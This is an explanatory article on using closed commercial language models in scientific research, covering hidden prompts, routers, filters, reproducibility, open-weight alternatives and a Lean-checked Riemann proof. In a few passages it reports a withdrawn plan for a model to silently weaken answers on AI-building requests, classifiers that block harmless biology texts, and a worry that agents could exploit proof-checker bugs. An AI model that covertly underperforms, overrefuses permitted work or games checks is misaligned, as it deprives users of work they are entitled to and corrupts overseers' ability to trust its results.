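# Using closed commercial language models in research: checking their truthfulness and the claims made about their training

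## What researchers can and cannot see in a commercial language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and works out which words are likely to come next. The best-known products are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Scientists in many fields now use them to sort documents, write code, stand in for survey respondents and look for proofs. Literature reviews find that this use is common and often growing. The companies sell access to the models but keep the training data, much of the training method and the weights secret. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what a model computes. A model that outsiders can only query is called a closed model.

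Some researchers would keep closed models out of research. Others would use them only where someone can check the output, and others would accept the secrecy if independent evaluators had inside access. Much of this disagreement depends on factual questions: whether the model behind a product name stays the same between experiments, whether a researcher can measure and correct its errors, whether the companies' published scores are reliable, and whether anyone outside can test what a company says about training.

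### How a company makes a model

The first stage is pretraining. The developer collects an enormous body of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each passage, the program assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the text contained more than 10 trillion tokens, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Earlier OpenAI models had written some of this text.

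After pretraining, a model continues text but is a poor assistant, so the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further to shape its behaviour. In one common form of fine-tuning, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions workers whom the company engages through outside platforms to choose between answers and to probe the models for failures.

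Pretraining and the later training on human feedback seem to contribute different things. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after the training on human feedback, but that training improved its scores on factuality and on following the behaviour OpenAI wanted. This is one company's test of one model, but it suggests that a researcher who studies the tone of a model's answers, its refusals or its apparent opinions is largely studying decisions a company made after pretraining.

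### Between the question and the answer

Someone who types a question into ChatGPT is using a system that contains more than a language model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as the entire hidden procedure that turns the user's text into the reply. The language model may be only one part of that procedure.

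The company usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's question. Few companies publish any part of the system prompts for their chat products, though Anthropic does for Claude. Small changes to a prompt can change a model's answers a good deal. When Claude Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, Anthropic fixed most of the problem by rewriting the system prompt used on its website, without changing the model's weights. A researcher who sends the same questions by another route, without that prompt, may well still see the worse behaviour.

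A single product name can cover several models, with software choosing which one answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends each question either to a fast model or to a slower one meant for harder problems. OpenAI kept retraining the router on signals from users, such as how often they switched models, so the rule for choosing a model kept changing. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models answered instead.

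Filters can also affect the answers researchers see. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and adds classifiers to Fable 5, which are programs that look for sensitive topics such as cybersecurity and biology. If a classifier detects such a topic in the chat application, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release) answers instead, and the user sees a notice. According to the original system card, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic also planned to weaken Fable 5's answers without telling the user when requests concerned building advanced AI models, an estimated 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested, and Anthropic withdrew the plan within days. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when the user carries a high-risk flag.

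The system may then search the web or run code, and it may generate a long intermediate text, known as reasoning, before the visible answer. Users cannot read the original reasoning. OpenAI's developer page *Reasoning models* explains that the company charges for reasoning tokens but does not show them. Anthropic shows a summary of Claude's thinking, and many of its models omit even that by default.

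At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system then picks one, which is called sampling. Most systems pick at random using these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often a less likely token comes up. Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, researchers cannot do this while the model's reasoning is on. GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off, so its temperature cannot be lowered.

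Outsiders cannot tell which component of a system is responsible for a good or bad answer, which Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem. This can make test scores misleading. Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because its filters send many of the questions to Opus 4.8. Without the filters, the same weights score far higher. Outsiders know this only because Anthropic published the explanation.

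### Degrees of openness

What a researcher can see depends on the kind of access the developer gives. Researchers usually use the API, which lets a program send text to a company's model and receive the answer. Some developers also publish the model's weights, which makes it an open-weight model. A fully open model comes with its training data and training code as well.

| Access | What a researcher can do | What usually stays hidden | Examples |
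|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | See what an ordinary user sees | System prompt, routing, sampling settings, and everything in the rows below | ChatGPT in a browser |
| API | Choose a model by name, write the instructions, send thousands of queries | Weights, training data, raw reasoning, most probabilities | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 |
| Open weights | Keep a copy, read every probability and internal state, change the weights | Training data and training code | DeepSeek-R1, Llama 2 |
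| Fully open | Search the training data, repeat or vary the training | Little, given enough computing power | OLMo, Pythia |

API access varies by model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model that customers can fine-tune through the API. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for the newer model, lists fine-tuning as unsupported. It also shows no dated snapshots (versions that the provider says it will not change).

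Many researchers are most affected by the loss of log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text. Michaelov and colleagues illustrate their use with a test of whether a model's text fits the physical world. A camper has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something. Leaves would be an unusual but possible filling, and water would be impossible. The researcher wants to know whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". The model's most probable answer doesn't settle this, since it may be neither word. Asking the model for the two probabilities doesn't help either, because the numbers it writes are also generated text, with no guaranteed relation to its internal probabilities. Some APIs return probabilities for the text the model has produced, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and its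 contemporary Jurassic-1 that returns them for words the researcher chooses.

With an open-weight model, these obstacles mostly disappear. The researcher can run the model without the company's prompt, router or filters, and can store a copy. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) describes storing a copy as a critical safeguard for reproducing published work. OpenAI offers both open-weight and hosted models. Programmers who run its open-weight model gpt-oss can see the raw reasoning, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* rules out this access for its hosted models for the time being.

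Releasing a model's weights does not reveal its training data. *Instella* (2025), which introduced a fully open family of models, notes that without this data nobody can reproduce the training, study how the choice of data affects performance, or easily audit the model for contamination, meaning test questions or answers in the training data. For this reason, many researchers object when companies call open-weight models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of that term, asks for detailed information about the data but does not require the data itself, a compromise that *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes as contested.

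A company that releases its model's weights does not necessarily disclose much else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build, test and distribute their models. Among the companies with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the overall mean of about 41.

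### How withholding became normal

OpenAI did not let outsiders download GPT-3 in 2020, but it described the model in detail. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) gave the model's size (175 billion parameters, another word for weights, in 96 layers), the training settings, the datasets and their shares in the mix, and a study of how far test questions had leaked into the training text. Three years later, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* used two sentences to explain how GPT-4 was made. OpenAI had trained the model on public and licensed data to predict the next token, then fine-tuned it on human feedback. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, its hardware, the amount of computing used, how the dataset was built or the training method. The rest of the report described at length what the model could do.

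Later releases followed that pattern. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the series, finds the information about recent models scattered over system cards, launch posts and product pages. The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. It is hard to tell how much of that fall reflects reduced disclosure, because Wan and colleagues had rewritten the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Still, the scores of several companies in both editions fell sharply (Meta's by 29 points, Mistral's by 37), and AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, stopped publishing the computing budget it had disclosed a year earlier. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

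### Three uses in science

How much the secrecy matters depends on what the model is doing in the research.

Sometimes researchers study the model itself, as when a linguist tests whether it can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The earlier points about prompts, routers and filters then apply directly to their conclusions. Michaelov and colleagues argue that researchers can use a closed model to prove that a behaviour exists, but need more access than companies now give to make claims about how a model generally performs, or why. They make an exception for research on how AI products affect people, which generally has to use closed products because hundreds of millions of people use them.

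In other work the model is a research instrument. A political scientist might have it label 50,000 newspaper articles as favourable or hostile to a policy, or answer a questionnaire as a retired farmer would. The model replaces a human coder or respondent, and the conclusions are about newspapers or voters. Researchers therefore need to know how often it errs, in which direction, and whether its errors are evenly distributed. Hidden safeguards around the model can affect the results in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a public-health researcher might use Claude Fable 5 through the API to label biology abstracts, some of which may trip the biology classifier. Anthropic blocks such requests by default, but if the researcher has switched on the automatic fallback, an older model labels the abstracts instead. Either way, the affected abstracts are not a random subset. They are likely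 to include harmless texts, since Anthropic acknowledges that it favoured broad coverage over precision when it launched these classifiers.

The third use is as an assistant that produces ideas, code or proofs, which researchers then check with a proof checker, software tests or an experiment. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on what produced it, and Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for one-off solutions that people can verify. Ideas are harder to check because an experiment can show that a suggested hypothesis is true but not that it is new, since the model may have learned it from someone's text during training.

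### Two things to verify

A researcher may need to verify two separate things. The first is whether the model's output is true. For example, a historian who asks Claude what year two countries signed a treaty can check the answer in a library, without help from Anthropic.

Researchers may also want to check whether a training claim is true, meaning a company's statement about what data or methods went into a model or stayed out of it. Suppose a historian has pasted an unpublished chapter into ChatGPT after opting out of training in the settings. OpenAI states that it may train its models, including GPT-6 Astra, on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. The historian cannot look up whether the chapter was kept out of training. OpenAI names only one public dataset in its summary of the training data, a large archive of web pages called Common Crawl, and describes the others by category.

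Outsiders can partly check some claims about training. Anthropic states that its web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, does not enter password-protected pages. A website's owner can look for the crawler in the site's access records. But Anthropic also trains on private datasets, and the owner cannot tell from those records whether the datasets include the same pages.

Test scores involve both kinds of verification, because a high score is evidence of ability only if the model did not see the questions during training. While preparing the GPT-4 report, OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally included portions of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, in the training data, and it left those results out. It could check for this because it had the data. In the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed how much its training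 data overlapped with the tests it reported.

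## The case for keeping closed models out of research

Since 2023, some linguists, political scientists and psychologists have argued that researchers should avoid closed models, with few exceptions. Several of them use language models in their own work. They object to depending on a system that nobody outside the company can preserve, inspect or rerun.

### What the critics want

*Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (Rogers et al., 2023) addresses researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds and tests language software. A paper in that field usually compares its new method with a baseline, an existing system that readers already know. For some years nearly everyone used BERT, a Google model whose weights anyone could download. By 2023 GPT-4 was the strongest model, and Rogers and colleagues did not want a closed model to replace BERT as the usual baseline. They proposed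 that a system that is "not open and reasonably reproducible" should not be a required baseline. Researchers could still compare their method with GPT-4, but reviewers could not insist on it. The paper also makes the broader claim that, as far as scientific publications are concerned, closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied".

Arthur Spirling, a political scientist then at New York University, made the case to a wider audience in *Nature* the same year. According to ChemistryViews' summary, *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, Spirling complained that outsiders do not know which documents went into these models, and that a company can change its training data or business plans at any time. Spirling wanted academics to pool their resources and build their own models. Spirling's example was BLOOM, which the company Hugging Face had built with over 1,000 volunteer researchers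 and some French government money. In Spirling's view, even free models from large companies, such as Meta's LLaMA, left scientists relying on the companies' goodwill.

In *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*, Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) argue that researchers who choose a closed model should have to justify that choice. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) ask psychology researchers to prioritise open models and standardise how they report their methods.

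One member of that group, Crockett (2026), argues in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* that researchers cannot account for a model's biases when OpenAI has not disclosed the training data, and that engineers adjust the models to suit the company's goals. Crockett also worries that as public funding shrinks, social scientists turn to the technology industry for money, and that this money and the ready-made tools draw them towards questions that suit the tools and the companies. A promise never to change a model would not address that worry, and downloading a company's weights would address it only partly, because the company still decided what the model learned.

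A linguist at the University of California, San Diego, says in *Open ‘AI’ models are the future* that "if you don’t control the model, you’re not doing controlled experiments".

Science already relies on commercial products, from microscopes to survey software, which is an obvious objection to excluding closed models. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024), which reviews the use of language models in cognitive science, accepts that such products matter but argues that language models differ because they are the object of study and researchers have little influence over them. For instance, a company's safeguards might push a model's moral judgments towards a particular view, which a psychologist could mistake for something the model had picked up from human writing. This argument works well for research about models, but less well when a model only labels newspaper articles,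 because it is then an instrument, like survey software.

Researchers also use other tools whose workings are secret. The University of Exeter's *Scientists increasingly depend on ‘black-box’ tools they cannot control or fully understand* describes satellite products with secret processing and wildlife tags that supply computed locations without the raw data. These examples weaken the case for a special rule about language models, but they don't make the secrecy harmless.

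### Three problems for anyone drawing conclusions

Michaelov and colleagues make the argument most fully. They consider studies whose conclusions should hold beyond the session in which the researcher ran the model, and sort them by purpose. Model evaluation establishes what a model does with a given input, such as how it scores on a test. Model comparison does this for two or more models. Model interpretability research examines why a model behaves as it does, using either its behaviour or its internal workings. They then describe three obstacles.

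A finding about a closed model is informative only if the model's name still refers to the same system later. Companies change their products, and they have not always announced the changes or made them for all users at once. Researchers also cannot assume that a small update has a small effect. Michaelov and colleagues cite work in which more pretraining data of a similar kind abruptly changed a model's internal state. Some products also adapt to a user's earlier conversations, so two researchers may get different answers on the same day. When the company retires a model, nobody can repeat the research on it. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which contributors revising a paper of their own could no longer reproduce their initial results, probably because the provider had changed something.

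A company could fix much of this by letting users name an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and giving outsiders reason to trust that it does both. As of March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that did all three. Even when a model is unchanged, software and hardware details can alter its answers, and companies rarely disclose those details.

Outsiders cannot tell which part of a product is responsible for an answer, which is the credit assignment problem described earlier. Michaelov and colleagues mention an experiment in which a model did better at arithmetic once it had a calculator. If the calculator were hidden, an observer would credit the model for the improvement. They see no reliable way for outsiders to avoid this problem. A company could help by hosting the bare model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, or by letting customers control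 the surrounding parts. Solving only the versioning problem would let researchers evaluate and compare whole products, but not explain why one did better.

The information restriction problem is that closed models don't return some of the information researchers need, such as their internal probabilities. A doctor who consults a model about a diagnosis needs to know how confident it is in its first choice, and most methods for estimating this use those probabilities. Linguists also prefer to use them when testing a model's grammar, by comparing the probability it gives to a correct sentence with the probability it gives to a nearly identical incorrect one. With a closed model, they have to show it both sentences and ask which is right. This tests the model's ability to answer questions about language, and earlier studies suggest that such tests favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.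 The workaround may therefore overstate how well closed models perform compared with most open ones.

Text answers are also hard to score. A program that searches for an exact phrase will miss correct answers that are worded differently, and a second language model used as a judge makes its own errors. Open-weight models have the same problem, but their users can use other measurements instead.

Michaelov and colleagues draw these conclusions about what each kind of model can support:

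| What the researcher wants to establish | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| That some system can do a thing at all (an existence proof) | Yes | Yes |
| A possible solution that someone can verify | Yes | Yes |
| How a model performs | Only in principle, if versioning is dealt with | Yes |
| Whether one model does better than another | Only in principle, if versioning and credit assignment are dealt with | Yes |
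| Why a model behaves as it does, judging by its behaviour | Only in principle, if all three problems are dealt with | Yes |
| Why it behaves as it does, judging by its internal workings | No | Sometimes; the training data or code may be necessary |

As the top two rows show, the argument allows some uses of closed models. If a closed model translates a difficult poem well even once, that shows a machine can do it, even if the company later changes the model. Similarly, a single dangerous answer is enough to show that a product can give one. Michaelov and colleagues also accept using a closed model's score as an upper benchmark for open models, much as translation researchers have long used Google Translate, and using a closed model to produce a mathematical proof if the proof is verified.

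### "Model A reasons better than model B"

Suppose a paper claims that closed model A reasons better than open-weight model B because A solved 820 of 1,000 logic problems and B solved 740. A gap of that size on so many problems is unlikely to be luck.

A year later another team repeats the test, and A solves 760. The second team cannot tell whether the first team made a mistake or the company changed the product. They can rule out a change in B by loading the same file of weights, and they should get close to 740 again, allowing for some randomness in how the system picks its words.

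The paper credits A's results to its reasoning, but the system sold as A might have written and run a short program for each problem, or found some of the puzzles on the web. It might also have refused forty problems because a filter mistook them for something dangerous, in which case the paper underrates the model. B had no such tools. The researchers could give it a code interpreter and a search engine to make the comparison fairer, but they would be guessing at what A had.

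With B, researchers can check how much more probable the right answer was than the wrong ones, and so whether a slight rewording might have changed the result. They see only A's answers, so they can't tell whether A did better because it is more capable, or whether it is just as sensitive to wording and was a little luckier in how the problems were phrased.

Researchers can then report only that the product called A solved 820 of these problems in a certain week. That helps someone choosing a product that week, but it does not establish that one language model reasons better than another.

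This reasoning seems right about causes but is stricter than necessary about performance. If A beats B every month for a year, on fresh problems and in several wordings, readers have decent evidence that A is better at such problems, even though no one outside the company can explain why. Pollsters also study populations that change between surveys, and they aren't expected to repeat a poll on last year's electorate.

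Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) found that the labels language models gave to texts varied more from one round to the next than those of human crowd workers. The exception was an open-weight Llama model that the researchers had installed themselves, which varied less than the people did. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, see a double standard in this comparison because it tested several models but only one pool of workers. They argue that a fair comparison would need several pools, since no one knows how much three new sets of research assistants would differ. Even so, they conclude that the trouble may lie with closed models more than with language models in general.

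### How far behind the open models are

Avoiding closed models puts researchers at a disadvantage if the open models are worse. Many groups have measured the gap in different ways, and they all find the closed models ahead by months. Michaelov and colleagues argue that reported performance alone is generally not a good reason to prefer a closed model, because the comparisons behind it are unreliable, but that conclusion is too hasty when such different measurements agree.

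Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that merges many tests into one index, found an average lag of four months. The average score gap was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

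Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026, and at about seven months for a test of reasoning from photographs of furniture assembly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two recent open-weight models matched closed ones from four to seven months earlier on AISI's own cybersecurity tests. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

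*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind closed ones on tests that anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions are private. This may be because developers of open models tune them to the public tests, or because the public questions have ended up in the training data. A research team's own documents are more like a private test, so a team with an unusual task should probably expect a wider gap than the headline figures suggest.

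All these figures compare commercial products with downloadable models, the kind of comparison that Michaelov and colleagues distrust. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the scores for Claude Fable 5 and one of its rivals are for the deployed systems, including their fallbacks to other models. So the figures cannot show how much of the lead comes from the language model. For someone choosing a service, though, the whole product is the right thing to compare.

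Whether the lag matters depends on the task. Mozilla analyzed how long a task AI agents can complete and found that both open and closed models could do jobs that take a person less than eight hours. Closed models could do jobs of eight to twelve hours about four months before open models could. If last year's closed models could already do what a researcher needs, the researcher loses very little by using an open model instead. A few months may matter a good deal to a researcher looking for a difficult proof, but the critics allow closed models there because someone can check the proof. Researchers lose more by avoiding closed models when only the newest ones do a task well and the results are hard to check, such as extracting subtle judgments from thousands of long documents.

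### Labelling text, and the computers it takes

Larger language models are often no better than smaller ones at sorting texts into categories. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compared two families of language model on political texts. Encoders, such as RoBERTa, are small models that learn to label texts from examples that people have labelled. Decoders, such as GPT and Gemma, generate text and can follow written instructions. Fine-tuned encoders beat the most advanced decoders on many labelling tasks, particularly with short texts and complicated categories.

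Open-weight decoders with up to 9 billion parameters did well but fell short on some tasks. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found the best balance of quality and cost between 20 and 40 billion parameters. Models above 70 billion were hard and expensive to run locally, and their stronger reasoning often did not improve the labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend running several open-weight models from different developers, then adding a closed one for comparison if any money remains. Their evidence comes from one field, and they stress that performance varies by task, but it weakens the case for choosing the most famous model on the assumption that it labels best.

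Open weights make a result repeatable, but the result can still be wrong. Three runs of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 on a task involving political advertising had F1 scores of 0.513, 0.512 and 0.514, and all of them contained many errors. F1 combines how many of the model's labels are correct with how many of the relevant texts it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Encoders have a different weakness, because the same RoBERTa model can score 0.81 or 0.90 depending on which labelled examples the researcher holds back for testing. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore advise repeating the split between training and test data many times and reporting the spread of scores.

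Such work needs only modest hardware. A model with 31 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 62 gigabytes, so it fits on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera estimate that renting processors for the models and tasks in their book usually costs 50 cents to $1.50 an hour, and many universities have their own.

The leading open-weight models, however, need more hardware than most academic departments have. Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, the parameters occupy 1.4 terabytes and would alone fill eighteen of those processors. A researcher with only a desktop machine must use models that lag further behind the best, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best performance of a year earlier or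 less. The San Diego linguist, who recommends trying such models, concedes that they are much weaker at recalling facts.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest renting access to open-weight models, which several companies run for a fee, some of them returning log-probabilities. Two research facilities, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, let researchers examine the internal states of widely used open-weight models for free. A researcher who rents has to trust the host to run the weights it advertises, but anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and repeat the work elsewhere, which is impossible with a closed model.

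### What the weights leave out

Someone who has downloaded all of a model's weights still doesn't know what text it was trained on. Each training passage slightly changes the same set of weights, and the finished weights contain no record of which passage caused which change. The weights are also far too small to hold the text. Ten trillion tokens of training text, for example, take up roughly 40 terabytes, over 600 times the size of a 31-billion-parameter model's weights. The model may be able to reproduce some passages, but its failure to reproduce one doesn't show that the passage was absent from the training data.

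This matters even for the comparison between A and B. If both models had public weights, other teams could repeat the test exactly, with no hidden tools, and examine every probability. But if A's developer had included the 1,000 logic problems in the training data, A's lead would reflect memory, and the repeated test might not reveal this. Michaelov and colleagues accept this limit and advise researchers to choose models with public training data where possible. They add that researchers studying how the data shapes behaviour may also need checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and several training runs from different random starting points.

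Few developers offer all this. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, names SmolLM and Marin as fully open families besides OLMo and Pythia. Mozilla describes another, Apertus, a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code. Apertus is close to what Spirling called for in 2023. But none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

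Some developers release only part of their training data. Nvidia, according to Lambert, releases much of the data behind its Nemotron models, but not all of it. A researcher who finds a test question in a partial release can prove that it was in the training data. But researchers usually need to know that a question was not in the training data, and they can't prove that from a partial release.

Kimi and GLM, two of the leading open-weight model families, are not fully open. A scientist who insists on public training data therefore accepts at least the lag that Raschka and Epoch AI measured, and probably a longer one. That lag is easily worth accepting in a study of how models acquire grammar, because the training data is part of the question. A historian who wants to transcribe old letters may reasonably care more about accuracy, which they can check against the originals.

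### What journals and conferences require

Few research venues have rules on using closed models, and those described here stop well short of a ban. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for major computational linguistics conferences, tells reviewers not to ask authors for closed models as baselines. This is essentially the rule Rogers and colleagues proposed, and it protects authors who leave closed models out without burdening those who use them. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no other research venue with a policy on studying closed models.

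*On the transparency of large AI models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an editorial in the data-science journal *Patterns*, acknowledged that closed models could often perform better than open ones and so would tempt researchers. The journal now "strongly" prefers research based on open-source models or, at minimum, work replicated with at least one open-weight model, according to *Don't black box your research* (Alvarado and Hufton, 2026). Its editors remain flexible about studies of AI's effects on society, where an open model may answer a different question. They also complain about research products whose makers do not name the underlying model.

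The editors, Alvarado and Hufton, draw on a distinction from *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses*, a guide by biologists (Dunn, Schultz and Musser, 2026). A language model is "on the data path" if someone repeating the published analysis would have to run it again, as when it classifies the documents in a study. It is off the path if it only wrote the classification code, which researchers can archive and run without the model. The editors worry most about closed models on the path. They warn that their journal, with its interest in AI methods, may count a model as on the path where another journal would not.

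Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to be stricter about closed models. They think authors should have to justify any general conclusion they draw from one and show how they dealt with the three problems, and that failing to do so is a valid reason to reject a paper.

The minimum that *Patterns* sets is easier to meet, but the results are harder to interpret when the open-weight and closed models disagree. The closed model may have a quirk, or the open-weight model may just be worse at the task, and authors can tell which only by comparing the outputs with correct answers. When the models agree, others can still reproduce the result with the open-weight model after the company withdraws the closed one.

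## The case for using closed models when their output can be checked

Many scientists use a language model to get a proof, a promising idea or a set of labels, and have no interest in the model itself. The argument for letting them use a closed model is that the secrecy of the program does not matter if they can check separately that its output is correct. A theorem, a forecast and 50,000 labelled newspaper articles need very different checks.

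### Discovery and justification

Philosophers were debating opaque neural networks before ChatGPT existed. The people who train a network can read every weight but usually cannot translate them into rules that explain why an input leads to a particular output. Publishing the weights doesn't remove this kind of opacity. Much of the philosophical literature suggested that scientists would struggle to justify claims based on such networks.

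Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that whether a model's opacity is a problem depends on how scientists use its output. The argument relies on the distinction between the context of discovery (how someone arrives at an idea) and the context of justification (the reasons for believing it). Scientists can use an opaque model for ideas about where to look, as they might use a hunch or a thought experiment, as long as the evidence for the eventual claim comes from elsewhere.

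Duede's clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected that a knot's geometry was connected to an algebraic quantity called its signature, but they did not know how. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for chance, so there was probably something to find. The researchers then worked out which measurements mattered most to the network's accuracy, narrowed them to three and formed a conjecture. Some specially constructed knots violated the first version, so they revised it and proved the following theorem:

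|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume ÷ (injectivity radius)³

The slope, the volume and the injectivity radius are geometric properties of the knot, and c is a constant. The proof does not depend on the network.

Duede's other example is a network that predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur much better than the existing theory did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.85 and the theory 0.583. Scientists compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three, previously thought irrelevant, that explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. A theory built on those quantities has less certain support than a theorem, but geophysicists can test it against real aftershocks without using the network.

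Duede accepts that the argument fails when the output is itself the finding, and cites predicted protein structures as an example. The argument also fails for the 50,000 labelled articles, because the labels are the study's data and no later step replaces them. Duede thinks justifying such outputs generally requires understanding the network's internal logic, since a good record on test cases gives only inductive support. That seems too strict. Scientists trust thermometers largely because they have compared them with known temperatures, and they can compare a model's labels with human ones in much the same way.

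Duede's examples also differ from the use of a commercial model, because the researchers trained those networks themselves on data they had assembled. Users of Claude or ChatGPT do not know what went into the model they are using.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all of the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). This puts the tightest possible limit on the error in mathematicians' formula for estimating how many primes lie below any given number. Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer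 can check mathematics.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking, and it applies the same rules whether a step came from a famous mathematician or a closed model. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof of that hypothesis as correct, so nobody had to trust Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic.

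The certification addressed whether the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

The first question matters because a computer checks the theorem as written in the code, which may not be the theorem people have in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The coded version is about natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 theorems in October 2026, but in some 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

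The Riemann proof was easier to check because the hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the formal statement long before anyone had a proof. Experts had vetted the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Other theorems are harder to check this way. In a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The mathematician who writes the blog Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked the key definitions carefully.

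Compiling the code can take more computing power than a mathematician has at hand. When Anthropic asked Xena's writer to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the writer's machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people compiled the code for the Riemann proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports compiling it on University of Waterloo servers.

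Lean's kernel could also be wrong. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people found several bugs in it and in other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked. People therefore ran several independently written checkers on the Riemann proof. Two come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code contained no hidden assumptions.

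Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. This is not worrying, because the verdict came from the checkers and did not depend on Claude's judgment. Rubinstein also published the scripts so that others could repeat the work.

A proof can be valid without anyone understanding it. By 22 November Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, but it reduced the hypothesis to thirteen claims and proved none of them outright. A shortened version of the Lean proof followed on 25 November, and it may be easier to study.

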